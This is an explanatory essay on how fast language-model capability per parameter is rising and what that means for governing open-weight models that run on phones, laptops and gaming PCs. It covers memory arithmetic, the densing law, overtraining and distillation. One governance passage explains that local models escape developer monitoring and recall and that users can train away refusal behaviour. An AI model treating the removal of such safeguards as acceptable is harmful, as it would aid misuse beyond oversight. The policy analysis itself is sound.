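# Is there a ceiling on AI capability per parameter, and what would it mean for governing models that run on home computers?

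## What is capability density, and what can a home computer run?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that combines those numbers with an input text to produce an output text. Most people use such models over the internet, through a company that keeps the numbers in a data centre and sells or gives away access. But some developers publish the numbers for anyone to download, and the smaller of these models run on a laptop or a gaming PC without any connection to the developer. These smaller models have improved quickly, and a home machine can now do work that required a data centre a year or two earlier. Whether this improvement has a limit matters for AI policy, because many of the measures that governments have introduced or proposed apply to the companies that train or host large models,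 and no company hosts a model that runs on a home computer.

### Parameters, tokens and two kinds of model

A model's parameters (or weights) are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train a model, a developer runs a huge quantity of tokens through it and adjusts the parameters step by step so that it predicts each next token a little better. The computation this takes is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*). Running a finished model takes far less computation. For each new token, the machine makes one pass through the parameters, adds the resulting token to the text and starts again. A home computer cannot train a strong model from scratch,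 but it can run one that somebody else trained, provided it can hold the model.

Until 2023, developers improved their best models largely by making them bigger. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. Then frontier models (the most capable at a given date) shrank. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. One reason was that once millions of people use a model, developers save money by training a smaller one on more text, because each answer then costs less to produce. After that, size alone was a poor guide to what a model could do.

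A model's size can also mean either its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token, called its active parameters. The two are equal in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. Google's Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), includes both designs. One is a dense model with 31 billion parameters. Another is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion in total but only about 4 billion active, so it produces text at roughly the speed of a 4-billion-parameter model. All 26 billion still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need a different group. The research group Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models outperform dense models with the same number of active parameters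 but do worse than dense models with the same total. For a home computer, the total matters more because memory is scarce.

### How much memory a model takes

The basic sum is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.8-27B, a dense open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each, which takes 54 GB for a model this size. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits reduces that to 27 GB, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to 13.5 GB. This rounding, called quantization, loses some accuracy, and how much depends on the method. Actual files are larger than these calculations imply. One published 4-bit version, *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, takes 19.5 GB because its maker left the most sensitive parts of the model at full precision.

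The machine also needs working memory for the text in progress. For each token so far, it stores two sets of numbers, called "keys" and "values", so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. According to the specification published by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a full record of the text, each with 4 heads of 256 numbers. In the other 48 layers, the stored state does not grow with the text. Each token therefore adds 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers, or about 66 KB at 16 bits per number. Eight thousand tokens take about half a gigabyte. The longest text the model handles without special settings, 262,144 tokens, takes 17 GB, nearly as much as the compressed model itself.

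The GeForce RTX 5090, the top consumer gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification. That is too little for the 19.5 GB Qwen3.8-27B file plus 17 GB of working memory. Halving the text length brings the total to about 28 GB, which leaves room for some 2 GB of software overhead. Epoch AI did a more general version of this calculation and concluded that the card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for its 24 GB predecessor. Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB of working memory for 8,000 tokens, but Qwen3.8-27B needs less than a tenth of that. It also assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, but the model's 4-bit file uses 0.72. These differences roughly cancel, so 40 billion is still a fair estimate.

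Laptops and phones have less memory. Apple's new 14-inch MacBook Pro starts at $2,899 with 24 GB, which the processor, the graphics chip and every open program share (Charlton 2026, *Apple's New Touchscreen MacBook Pro Costs Up to $14,549*). The iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB and starts at $1,199 (MacRumors 2026). The gaming card is now the most expensive of these. It once sold for under $2,000, but the cheapest offer listed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* in November 2026 was $6,599 for the card alone.

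| Machine | Memory | Price, autumn 2026 | Parameters that would fill it at 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | from $6,599 | 16 billion | 64 billion |
| 14-inch MacBook Pro, base model | 24 GB | $2,899 | 12 billion | 48 billion |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | from $1,199 | 6 billion | 24 billion |

The last two columns are upper bounds that leave no room for working memory or the rest of the system. In practice, the phone has the least room to spare. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, which Google built for phones and similar devices, take 1.1 and 2.5 GB in their mobile versions.

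These limits are somewhat flexible. A computer can keep part of a model in its ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a graphics card's but slower, so the model runs more slowly. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Local AI Governance* that mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because they use only a fraction of their parameters at any moment. For policy purposes, a local model is an open-weight model that runs at usable speed on consumer hardware, meaning a phone, a laptop or desktop with at most one gaming card, or a comparable home machine. Many open-weight models don't meet this definition. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, is free to download, but the full version needs several data-centre servers. Only heavily quantized versions have run on high-end home machines.

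Memory in home devices is hardly growing. The iPhone 18 Pro has the same 12 GB as the model before it. Chip makers cannot meet demand for memory, and The Next Web reported that Asus and Gigabyte, which sell cards built on NVIDIA's chips, had raised prices twice in 2026. For now, most improvements in what a home computer can do have to come from better models of the same size.

### The same score from fewer parameters

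Capability density measures that gain. Informally, it is how much ability a model packs into each parameter. The formal version compares the model with a fixed reference family, based on how many parameters a model in that family would need to do equally well.

LM Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes are used to score each model. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, scores 1,275. Mistral Small 3, which the French company Mistral released 19 months later, in January 2025, has the same score with 24 billion parameters, one seventy-fifth as many. At 4 bits each, GPT-4's parameters would take up 900 GB, the memory of about 28 gaming cards, while Mistral Small 3's take up 12 GB and fit easily on one.

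The factor of 75 is an illustration and should not be used in a forecast, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's size and people voting on short chats reward a pleasant manner as well as ability. Epoch AI also cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. The ratio depends on the test too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Mistral Small 3 scored 46% and GPT-4 scored 31%. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, shrank 142-fold between 2022 and 2024, from 540 billion parameters to 3.8 billion. A more recent comparison covers only coding tasks and gives a factor of about 15. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, beat an earlier Qwen model of 397 billion parameters, according to Local AI Master's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026).

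### What a "ceiling" might mean

The word "ceiling" covers at least three different claims about small models, and they have very different consequences.

A ceiling could mean that density stops rising, so that a given ability needs as many parameters next year as it does this year. Home models could still improve if home machines got more memory, since a 64 GB card holds twice as many parameters as a 32 GB card. Conversely, the best 27-billion-parameter model could stop improving while density keeps rising among smaller models, so that a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone gains the abilities of today's 27-billion-parameter model.

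A stronger claim is that home-sized models stop improving because a model of that size cannot exceed a certain level of capability, however well it is trained. This is a density ceiling in the strict sense. Some such limit must exist, since 27 billion numbers of finite precision can hold only a finite amount of information, but its height is disputed. Erdil thought in 2024 that very small models would probably run into limits even with excellent training data, and suggested that they might lose track of long texts or lack the pattern recognition that harder problems require. Models with 27 billion parameters had not visibly reached a ceiling by August 2026. Qwen reports that its 27-billion-parameter model rose from 13.3 in version 3.6 to 42.2 in version 3.8 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, with no change in size. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose only from 87.8 to 89.2, but scores that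 close to 100 have little room to rise, so the small gain is weak evidence of a limit in the model.

Or the claim may be only that local models will always be behind the frontier. This is the easiest of the three to believe, because a company with a data centre can apply most of the tricks that improve a small model to a large one, and then use far more computation to run it.

A permanent lag behind the frontier offers much less safety than it seems to. Governments worry about models reaching an absolute level of capability at which they give serious help to someone attempting large-scale harm, for instance with a biological weapon. How far a model trails the best one in the world doesn't change how much help it gives. Suppose that on some scale this danger threshold is 100, frontier models are at 90 and gain 10 points a year, and local models are at 80 and gain 5. Frontier models reach the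 threshold after one year. Local models reach it after four, even though the frontier is by then at 130 and the gap has tripled from 10 points to 30. If local models instead level off at 95, they never reach it.

Of the three claims, only a halt in the improvement of home-sized models would keep them below the threshold, and only if they stopped improving before they reached it. A halt in density growth would have the same effect for as long as home machines stayed the same size and nobody found another way to get more out of each parameter. A permanent lag would only delay the crossing, but the delay provides an adaptation buffer, the period in which society can prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In some fields, preparation may even raise the threshold. For example, a hacking tool does less damage once defenders have used a stronger model to find and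 repair the flaws it exploits. It is harder to see what could provide similar protection against a new pathogen within a few months.

### Why it matters where a model runs

When a model runs in its developer's data centre, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for suspicious use, refuse certain requests, close an account, or withdraw the model. Sokhansanj argues that AI safety policy has tacitly assumed that AI will run in data centres where somebody can see the computers.

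Running a model locally removes each of these controls. Prompts and answers never leave the user's machine, so outsiders can't see them without breaking into it. Any tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the model's parameters, which the user can change with further training, on the machine or on cheap rented servers. The developer also can't recall the model. If it turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but every copy already downloaded will keep working, even offline.

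Many people choose local models for these reasons. Hospital researchers have used them to remove names from radiology reports without sending the reports to a company, and lawyers can use them to keep confidential material off servers that log every prompt. Political activists have similar motives where the state monitors the big platforms.

Open-weight models too large for a home machine fall in between. Their developers no longer control them, but someone still has to own or rent the servers, and Sokhansanj observes that this investment and physical presence make oversight easier. A regulator could in principle require a hosting company to know its customers or to cut one off, but a model running on a laptop has no hosting company. This makes misuse of local models hard to trace, which also hampers research. Sokhansanj concedes that the evidence on such misuse is limited and largely extrapolated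 from AI in general.

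## How fast has capability per parameter risen?

Comparing models in pairs gave factors as far apart as 15 and 75. Estimating a growth rate requires measuring many models in the same way and plotting the results by date. The best-known attempt, by first author Xiao Chaojun and a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was published as a preprint in December 2024 and, with more models, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Under the resulting "densing law", the highest capability density among open-weight models doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows nearly elevenfold a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025). At this pace, what takes 27 billion parameters and a gaming card today would take 2.5 billion parameters and a phone in a year.

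### How the densing law works

Density is a ratio of sizes, so Xiao and colleagues first had to establish how much ability a given size buys. They took a family of small reference models that share a training recipe and differ in size, and used it to relate size to loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to the test questions, so lower is better:

L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

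N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. More parameters or more training text reduces the loss, with diminishing returns.

A separate curve relates loss to the benchmark score S:

S = d + c ÷ (1 + exp(γ(L − L₀)))

This curve is S-shaped. A model with a high loss scores d, the score expected from guessing. As the loss falls past L₀, the score climbs steeply, then flattens out at c + d. Estimating loss first is useful because very small models score no better than chance on hard tests, while their loss still improves smoothly with size. The team fitted the S-curve on models with under 4 billion parameters and found that it roughly predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

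To measure a new model, the team ran both formulas backwards. The model's score gives an equivalent loss:

L = L₀ + (1 ÷ γ) × ln(c ÷ (S − d) − 1)

The loss in turn gives the size E of the reference model that would do equally well if trained on a fixed amount of text, D₀:

E = [a ÷ (L − b × D₀^(−β))]^(1/α)

E is the model's effective parameter size, and its capability density is E ÷ N. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition.

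MiniCPM-3-4B, a 2024 model that the Tsinghua team helped develop, has 4 billion parameters. It scores as well as a reference model with about 12 billion, so its density is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. Google's Gemma-2-9B, from the same year, also has a density of about 3, matching a reference model with some 27 billion parameters. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1, so a reference model with less than a tenth of its parameters would have scored as well. The best density therefore rose more than thirtyfold in about a year and a half.

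Doubling a model's density does not necessarily double its ability. If α were 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), doubling the number of parameters would cut the size-dependent part of the loss by 19%. Whether that difference is noticeable depends on where the model sits on the S-curve.

The law itself is a straight line through the logarithms of the record densities:

ln(highest density so far) = A × t + B

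Here t is the number of days since the release of Llama-1. In the first version of the preprint, A was about 0.0073, which means a doubling every 95 days. The preprint covered 29 models, and its usually quoted doubling time is 3.3 months. The journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives 3.5 months. With the extra models, the yearly growth factor fell only from about 12 to about 11. Over the 26 months covered, doubling every 3.5 months compounds to a roughly 170-fold increase.

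The line runs through the records, so it does not describe the average model. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024 but far from the densest, because Meta could not afford to train something that large as thoroughly as a small model. The record is still the right measure of what a home computer can do, because anybody can download the record holder. But a record can never fall, so a line through records looks tidier than the full set of models. The record also rises partly because more developers are trying. The good fit in the preprint (an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect) is therefore weaker evidence of a regular process than it appears.

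The team measured only base models, which have not had the further training that teaches models to follow instructions or reason at length. Most of the models people run at home have had that training, and the 3.5-month figure does not include whatever capability it adds.

Xiao and colleagues also combined their law with the falling price of computing power, and concluded that the effective size of the largest model that can run on a chip at a fixed price doubles every 88 days. That estimate has held up poorly because home machines have stopped gaining memory.

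### The size needed for a given score

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found almost the same rate with a simpler method that needs no reference family. Puri, a researcher at RAND, downloaded test results for over 5,000 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests, including GPQA, competition mathematics and a harder version of MMLU. Puri then chose an average score, such as 35%, and looked at the models above it at each date to find the 25th percentile of their sizes, the size below which a quarter of them fall. An exponential curve through these points shows how fast the required size shrinks.

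The model size needed to score 35% shrank about tenfold in a year. Puri found large declines at four other score levels between 30% and 50%, and the trend looked similar on each test individually. The results were consistent when Puri held size constant and compared scores. Meta's Llama models improved in all three size classes, and the classes' scores roughly converged at about 45%.

The leaderboard records when somebody tested a model, which can be long after its release, so Puri dated each model by the first upload of its configuration file. He confirmed that these dates matched the public announcements for Llama, Mistral and Phi-2. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its web references date from May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then.

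A percentile depends on what people choose to upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one good 7-billion-parameter model, the 25th percentile falls even though nobody has built anything better. The highest average on the whole leaderboard was 52%, so the 50% curve must rest on few models. Puri also acknowledges that many people suspect developers of fitting their models to the tests. Still, the two studies used different tests and different statistics, and both found a rate of ten to twelve times a year, so the Tsinghua figure is unlikely to be an accident of its elaborate method. But both studies rely on public benchmarks and could share an error.

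### Training compute and price

Other well-known rates of AI progress are for different quantities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

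C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from three generations of Llama, in each of which Meta used one recipe to train models of several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. The plausible range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

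MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, asked how quickly others can repeat what a leading developer has done. For each of a series of capability levels, the analysis fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. These figures are higher than the sixfold estimate partly because the two analyses treat distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, differently. Ho and colleagues excluded them because their own training compute understates the total compute needed to produce them. The MIRI analysis includes them, which is reasonable because a follower can learn from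 the leader's model.

The 60-fold figure is fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that such trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models and sometimes give absurd slopes, such as 30,000-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range from two to fifty. The analyst who calculated the 60-fold figure does not rely on it either, and expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from two to two hundred.

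For users, the practical measure is price. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, for April 2024 to October 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of running the test at a constant score fell five- to tenfold a year. The rate depended heavily on the score, and on GPQA Diamond it was 31-fold for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Price also reflects competition and cheaper chips, so they repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which any company can host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about threefold a year.

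| What a given capability requires less of | Source | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (densest base model) | Tsinghua University | about 11-fold |
| Parameters (25th percentile of models above a score) | Puri | about 10-fold |
| Training compute (frontier models) | Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold; range 1 to 50 |
| Training compute (cheapest model to catch up) | MIRI | 16- to 60-fold |
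| Price of running a test | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold |
| Price, open-weight models, without hardware gains | Gundlach and colleagues | about 3-fold |

The rows estimate more than one speed, because a saving in training compute is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain in density. If a developer halves a model's size and trains it on twice as much text, it uses the same compute, and if the smaller model is as good as the larger one, density has doubled with no change in compute efficiency. Meta did something similar when it trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and so used about ten times as much compute per parameter. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU with a ninth of the parameters.

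The measures can diverge widely, as one pair of models shows. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, seven and a half months after the dense Qwen2.5-72B. MIRI compared the two as a check on its trend and found the newer one more capable. It has 30 billion parameters in total, 2.4 times fewer than the older model, and 3 billion active parameters, 24 times fewer. It also took about a tenth of the compute to train. But it costs more to run, because its price per token is similar and it writes many more tokens per answer. Some of its lead comes from this longer reasoning, since the two base models were about equally capable.

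If the parameters required fell elevenfold a year, we might expect the hardware-adjusted price of running open-weight models to fall about as fast, but it fell only threefold a year. Longer answers explain part of the difference, and the two estimates cover periods that only partly overlap. I don't think this refutes the densing law, but it is a reason to suspect that the law's 3.5-month doubling time is at the fast end of the plausible range.

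### How far to trust the doubling time

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, call the Tsinghua result "very suspect", but they agree that models of a given size have improved on tests such as MMLU, often dramatically. They object that Xiao and colleagues calibrated density on a family of tiny in-house models, failed to control for obvious confounding factors, and used statistical methods that inflate the result's significance. They raise these objections in footnotes without developing them, but the one about the in-house models can be checked against the formulas.

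If the reference family is uniformly mediocre, every model's density rises by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. But an error in α, the steepness of the family's curve, does change the doubling time. The exponent in the formula for effective size is 1/α, so for the same improvement in loss, the growth rate of density is inversely proportional to α. If the team had put α at 0.3 when the right value for larger models was 0.4, the true doubling time would be 4.7 months instead of 3.5, and density would grow by a factor of about 6 a year instead of 11. Extrapolating from tiny models to an effective size of 27 billion parameters could easily introduce an error of that kind.

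The estimates for training compute, where k plays the role of α, show the same sensitivity with real data. Ho and colleagues got a fourfold yearly reduction when they took k from Llama 2 alone, and a twentyfold reduction when they took it from Llama 3.1. They could not explain why the two families differed so much.

Sturgeon and Chan also ask whether the law merely reflects developers using more and more compute to train small models. The Llama figures suggest that it probably does, to a large extent. This makes no difference to someone who downloads a model, because the developer has already paid for the training. But it matters a lot for forecasts, because a tenfold increase in training text is hard to repeat every two years.

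Leaked test questions are another problem. Xiao and colleagues took most scores from developers' own reports, and they acknowledge that many developers mix exercise-style data into the training of base models, which can bring in material close to the tests. Leakage has probably grown, because the tests have been online for longer and developers have more reason to do well on them. If so, the measured doubling time is too short. Constant leakage would inflate old and new densities alike and leave the trend unchanged. Epoch AI expects benchmark tuning to exaggerate progress somewhat but not hugely, because models also improve at tasks outside the tests.

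Even honest scores become unreliable near the top of a test. On an S-curve from 0 to 100%, going from 95% to 97% implies a fall in loss more than six times as large as going from 50% to 52%. A few lucky answers, or a few errors in the answer key, can then add billions of parameters to a model's effective size. A model that scores above the curve's upper limit has no finite effective size. The tests therefore need replacing as models improve, and the new density figures may not be comparable with the old.

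The estimate also depends on whether N counts total or active parameters. If the two Qwen base models are treated as equally capable, density rose 2.4-fold in seven and a half months by total parameters, doubling about every six months, and 24-fold by active parameters, doubling in under two months. A single pair can't establish a trend, but the published doubling time of 3.5 months lies between these two figures, which differ only in what counts as a parameter. For a home computer, the total is the safer choice.

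The law describes performance on reasoning, coding and exam questions. Li found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that recall of obscure facts does not follow it.

### Evidence from 2026

The journal version's data end in April 2025, and newer evidence uses different measures. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) keeps the machine constant. The best open-weight model that a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 points in 24 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The article describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months. That figure can't be compared with the densing law's 3.5 months, because it is based on index points rather than parameters, and a rise from 10 to 20 points may not be as large a gain as a rise from 20 to 40. The laptop also wasn't typical, since one of the models listed takes up about 110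 GB.

Two entries in the same list, both at 4 bits per parameter, are more telling. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model from mid-2025, takes 57 GB and scores 23. Gemma 4 26B, from 2026, takes 14 GB and scores 31. The newer model scores higher with a quarter of the memory, and this comparison uses total size, the stricter measure. This result and the jump in the software engineering score of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model between April and August 2026 indicate that density was still rising well after the published trend line ends.

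How fast capability per parameter rises may depend on who builds the models as well as on the date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and separated the effect of training compute from that of release date and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, where all home-sized models are, the developer's know-how mattered more. A trend in record capability per parameter therefore depends on a few unusually skilled developers, and it could slow if they stopped publishing their small models.

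For policy, the uncertainty about the rate matters because it changes how long a small model would take to match a large one. Suppose an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, which needs a data centre, gains some worrying ability. If capability per parameter rises elevenfold a year, a 27-billion-parameter model would match it after about 14 months. At fourfold a year, the rate that the Qwen pair gives for total parameters, it would take just under two years.

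## What do better data and distillation add to a small model?

The simplest way to improve a small model is to train it on more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training compute gives the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They used this ratio to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. But the ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the finished model. Erdil pointed out that including it favours fewer parameters and more tokens. Developers call training beyond the ratio overtraining. The model still improves, but less than a larger model would have with the same compute.

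### More text per parameter

Among open-weight models, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. By August 2025, recent models had about 400 tokens per parameter, roughly 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of this rise comes from the shift to mixture-of-experts models, as a few rows from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* show.

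| Model | Year | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |

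Counting total parameters, the two giant Chinese models at the bottom were trained on about as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla. Developers instead overtrain the home-sized dense models. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, which is more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Each further increase in training text reduces a model's loss by less. The loss formula behind the densing law includes the term b × D^(−β), where D is the amount of training text. If β were 0.3 (again a value for illustration), ten times as much text would halve this term, and the next tenfold increase would remove only a quarter of the original. More text doesn't shrink the term for the number of parameters, so the loss has a floor at any fixed model size. The supply of text is also a problem. A 27-billion-parameter model at 400 tokens per parameter needs 11 trillion tokens,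 and two more years of growth at 3.1-fold a year would bring that to over 100 trillion.

Developers nevertheless have a reason to go further. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked what ratio of training text to parameters is best if the user lets the model attempt each problem many times. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the computation a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. Using formulas fitted to 106 models, they found that, for a fixed amount of computation on attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. They then built heavily overtrained models, which did perform better and kept their advantage after further training. But all the models had under a billion parameters,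 and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which helps only a user who can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

Heavy overtraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions). In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training. Later snapshots were always better before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the snapshot at 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and only as good as the one at 1.5 trillion. Longer training seems to make a model more easily damaged by changes to its parameters. When the team added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters of tiny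 test models, the damage grew with the number of training tokens, until it outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

Most home-sized models are probably still short of that point. OLMo-1B began to get worse at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the turning point rises in proportion to size, which is a guess, a 27-billion-parameter model would reach it at nearly 70 trillion tokens.

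Some of the damage is avoidable. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models with a range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Among versions that fitted the new examples equally well, those trained with lower learning rates kept more of their general ability. They trace the fragility to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining (the long first phase on general text), which leaves the model in a state where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. If they are right, a shortage of parameters is not the whole explanation, and a better training procedure could postpone the problem.

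Overtrained models may also be a poor base for larger ones. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) tested this by growing a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 1 billion and continuing its training up to 200 tokens per parameter. By the end, the larger model's loss was falling slightly more slowly than the usual formula predicts.

### Better text

A developer can also choose the training text more carefully. Microsoft's phi models made this approach famous in 2023. The first was a small coding model trained on code filtered for its teaching value and on textbook-style passages written by a larger model. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in Stanford HAI's comparison of MMLU scores was a later phi model. Microsoft still used overtraining, though. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 4.8 trillion training tokens for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 medium, about 340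 per parameter.

It is hard to judge from finished models how much better text helps, because developers change everything at once. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, separates the effect of text from that of model design. It takes one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trains models on combinations of the two, and scores them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier predicts will improve a model. Switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while switching from the oldest design to the newest cut it 3.7-fold. Measured directly, both changes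 together cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains from text and design were mostly independent of each other, and adding one effect for each accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

These savings in compute translate into much smaller gains in density. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and the amount of training text grow in proportion, so the best size rises with the square root of compute. A 15-fold saving over six years therefore makes the model only about four times smaller. Under the densing law, density grows elevenfold in one year. Even if that rate is too high by half, better filtering and published design improvements explain only a small part of the growth. Most of the rest has to come from overtraining, synthetic text, distillation and the other training that developers add.

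The experiment was very small, however. It used at most 10^19 operations, which suits a model of roughly 0.3 billion parameters, and it didn't test synthetic text. Some design improvements help only larger models. Filtering probably helps small models more, because junk takes up their limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb almost anything.

Filtering also makes overtraining harder. A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens must repeat the same pages dozens of times. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes this as worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. A 27-billion-parameter model needs an enormous amount of well-selected text.

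Synthetic text, which a model writes from scratch or produces by rephrasing web pages, is the obvious way to make up for a limited supply of web text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* collects some recent results. Quality filtering for FineWeb-Edu, a public collection, made each token worth about eight unfiltered ones. BeyondWeb's rephrased pages sped up training 7.7-fold. OLMo 3, from the research institute AI2, matched Qwen3-32B with about a sixth of the tokens. Multiplying these factors would be misleading, because each has a different baseline and OLMo 3 also used distillation. The results also leave open whether synthetic text can keep replacing new web text. The collections in the controlled comparison were mostly narrower and narrower selections from the same web crawl, which is finite, so progress from better data will stall if synthetic text adds little.

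### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary training, each position in the text has one correct next token, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gave it. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the smaller model (the student) learns to match them all:

L = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

The sum runs over all tokens a, where p(a) is the probability the teacher gives token a and q(a) is the probability the student gives it. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The text itself shows only one continuation, but a teacher might give 70% to "Canberra", 10% to "a" and almost nothing to "purple". One example therefore gives the student a ranking of continuations that it would otherwise have to infer from many texts.

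This method requires the teacher's probabilities, so the developer usually has to own the teacher or download it. Another method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes solutions to a set of problems, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Strictly speaking, "distillation" means only the method that uses probabilities, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, but most people now use the word for both.

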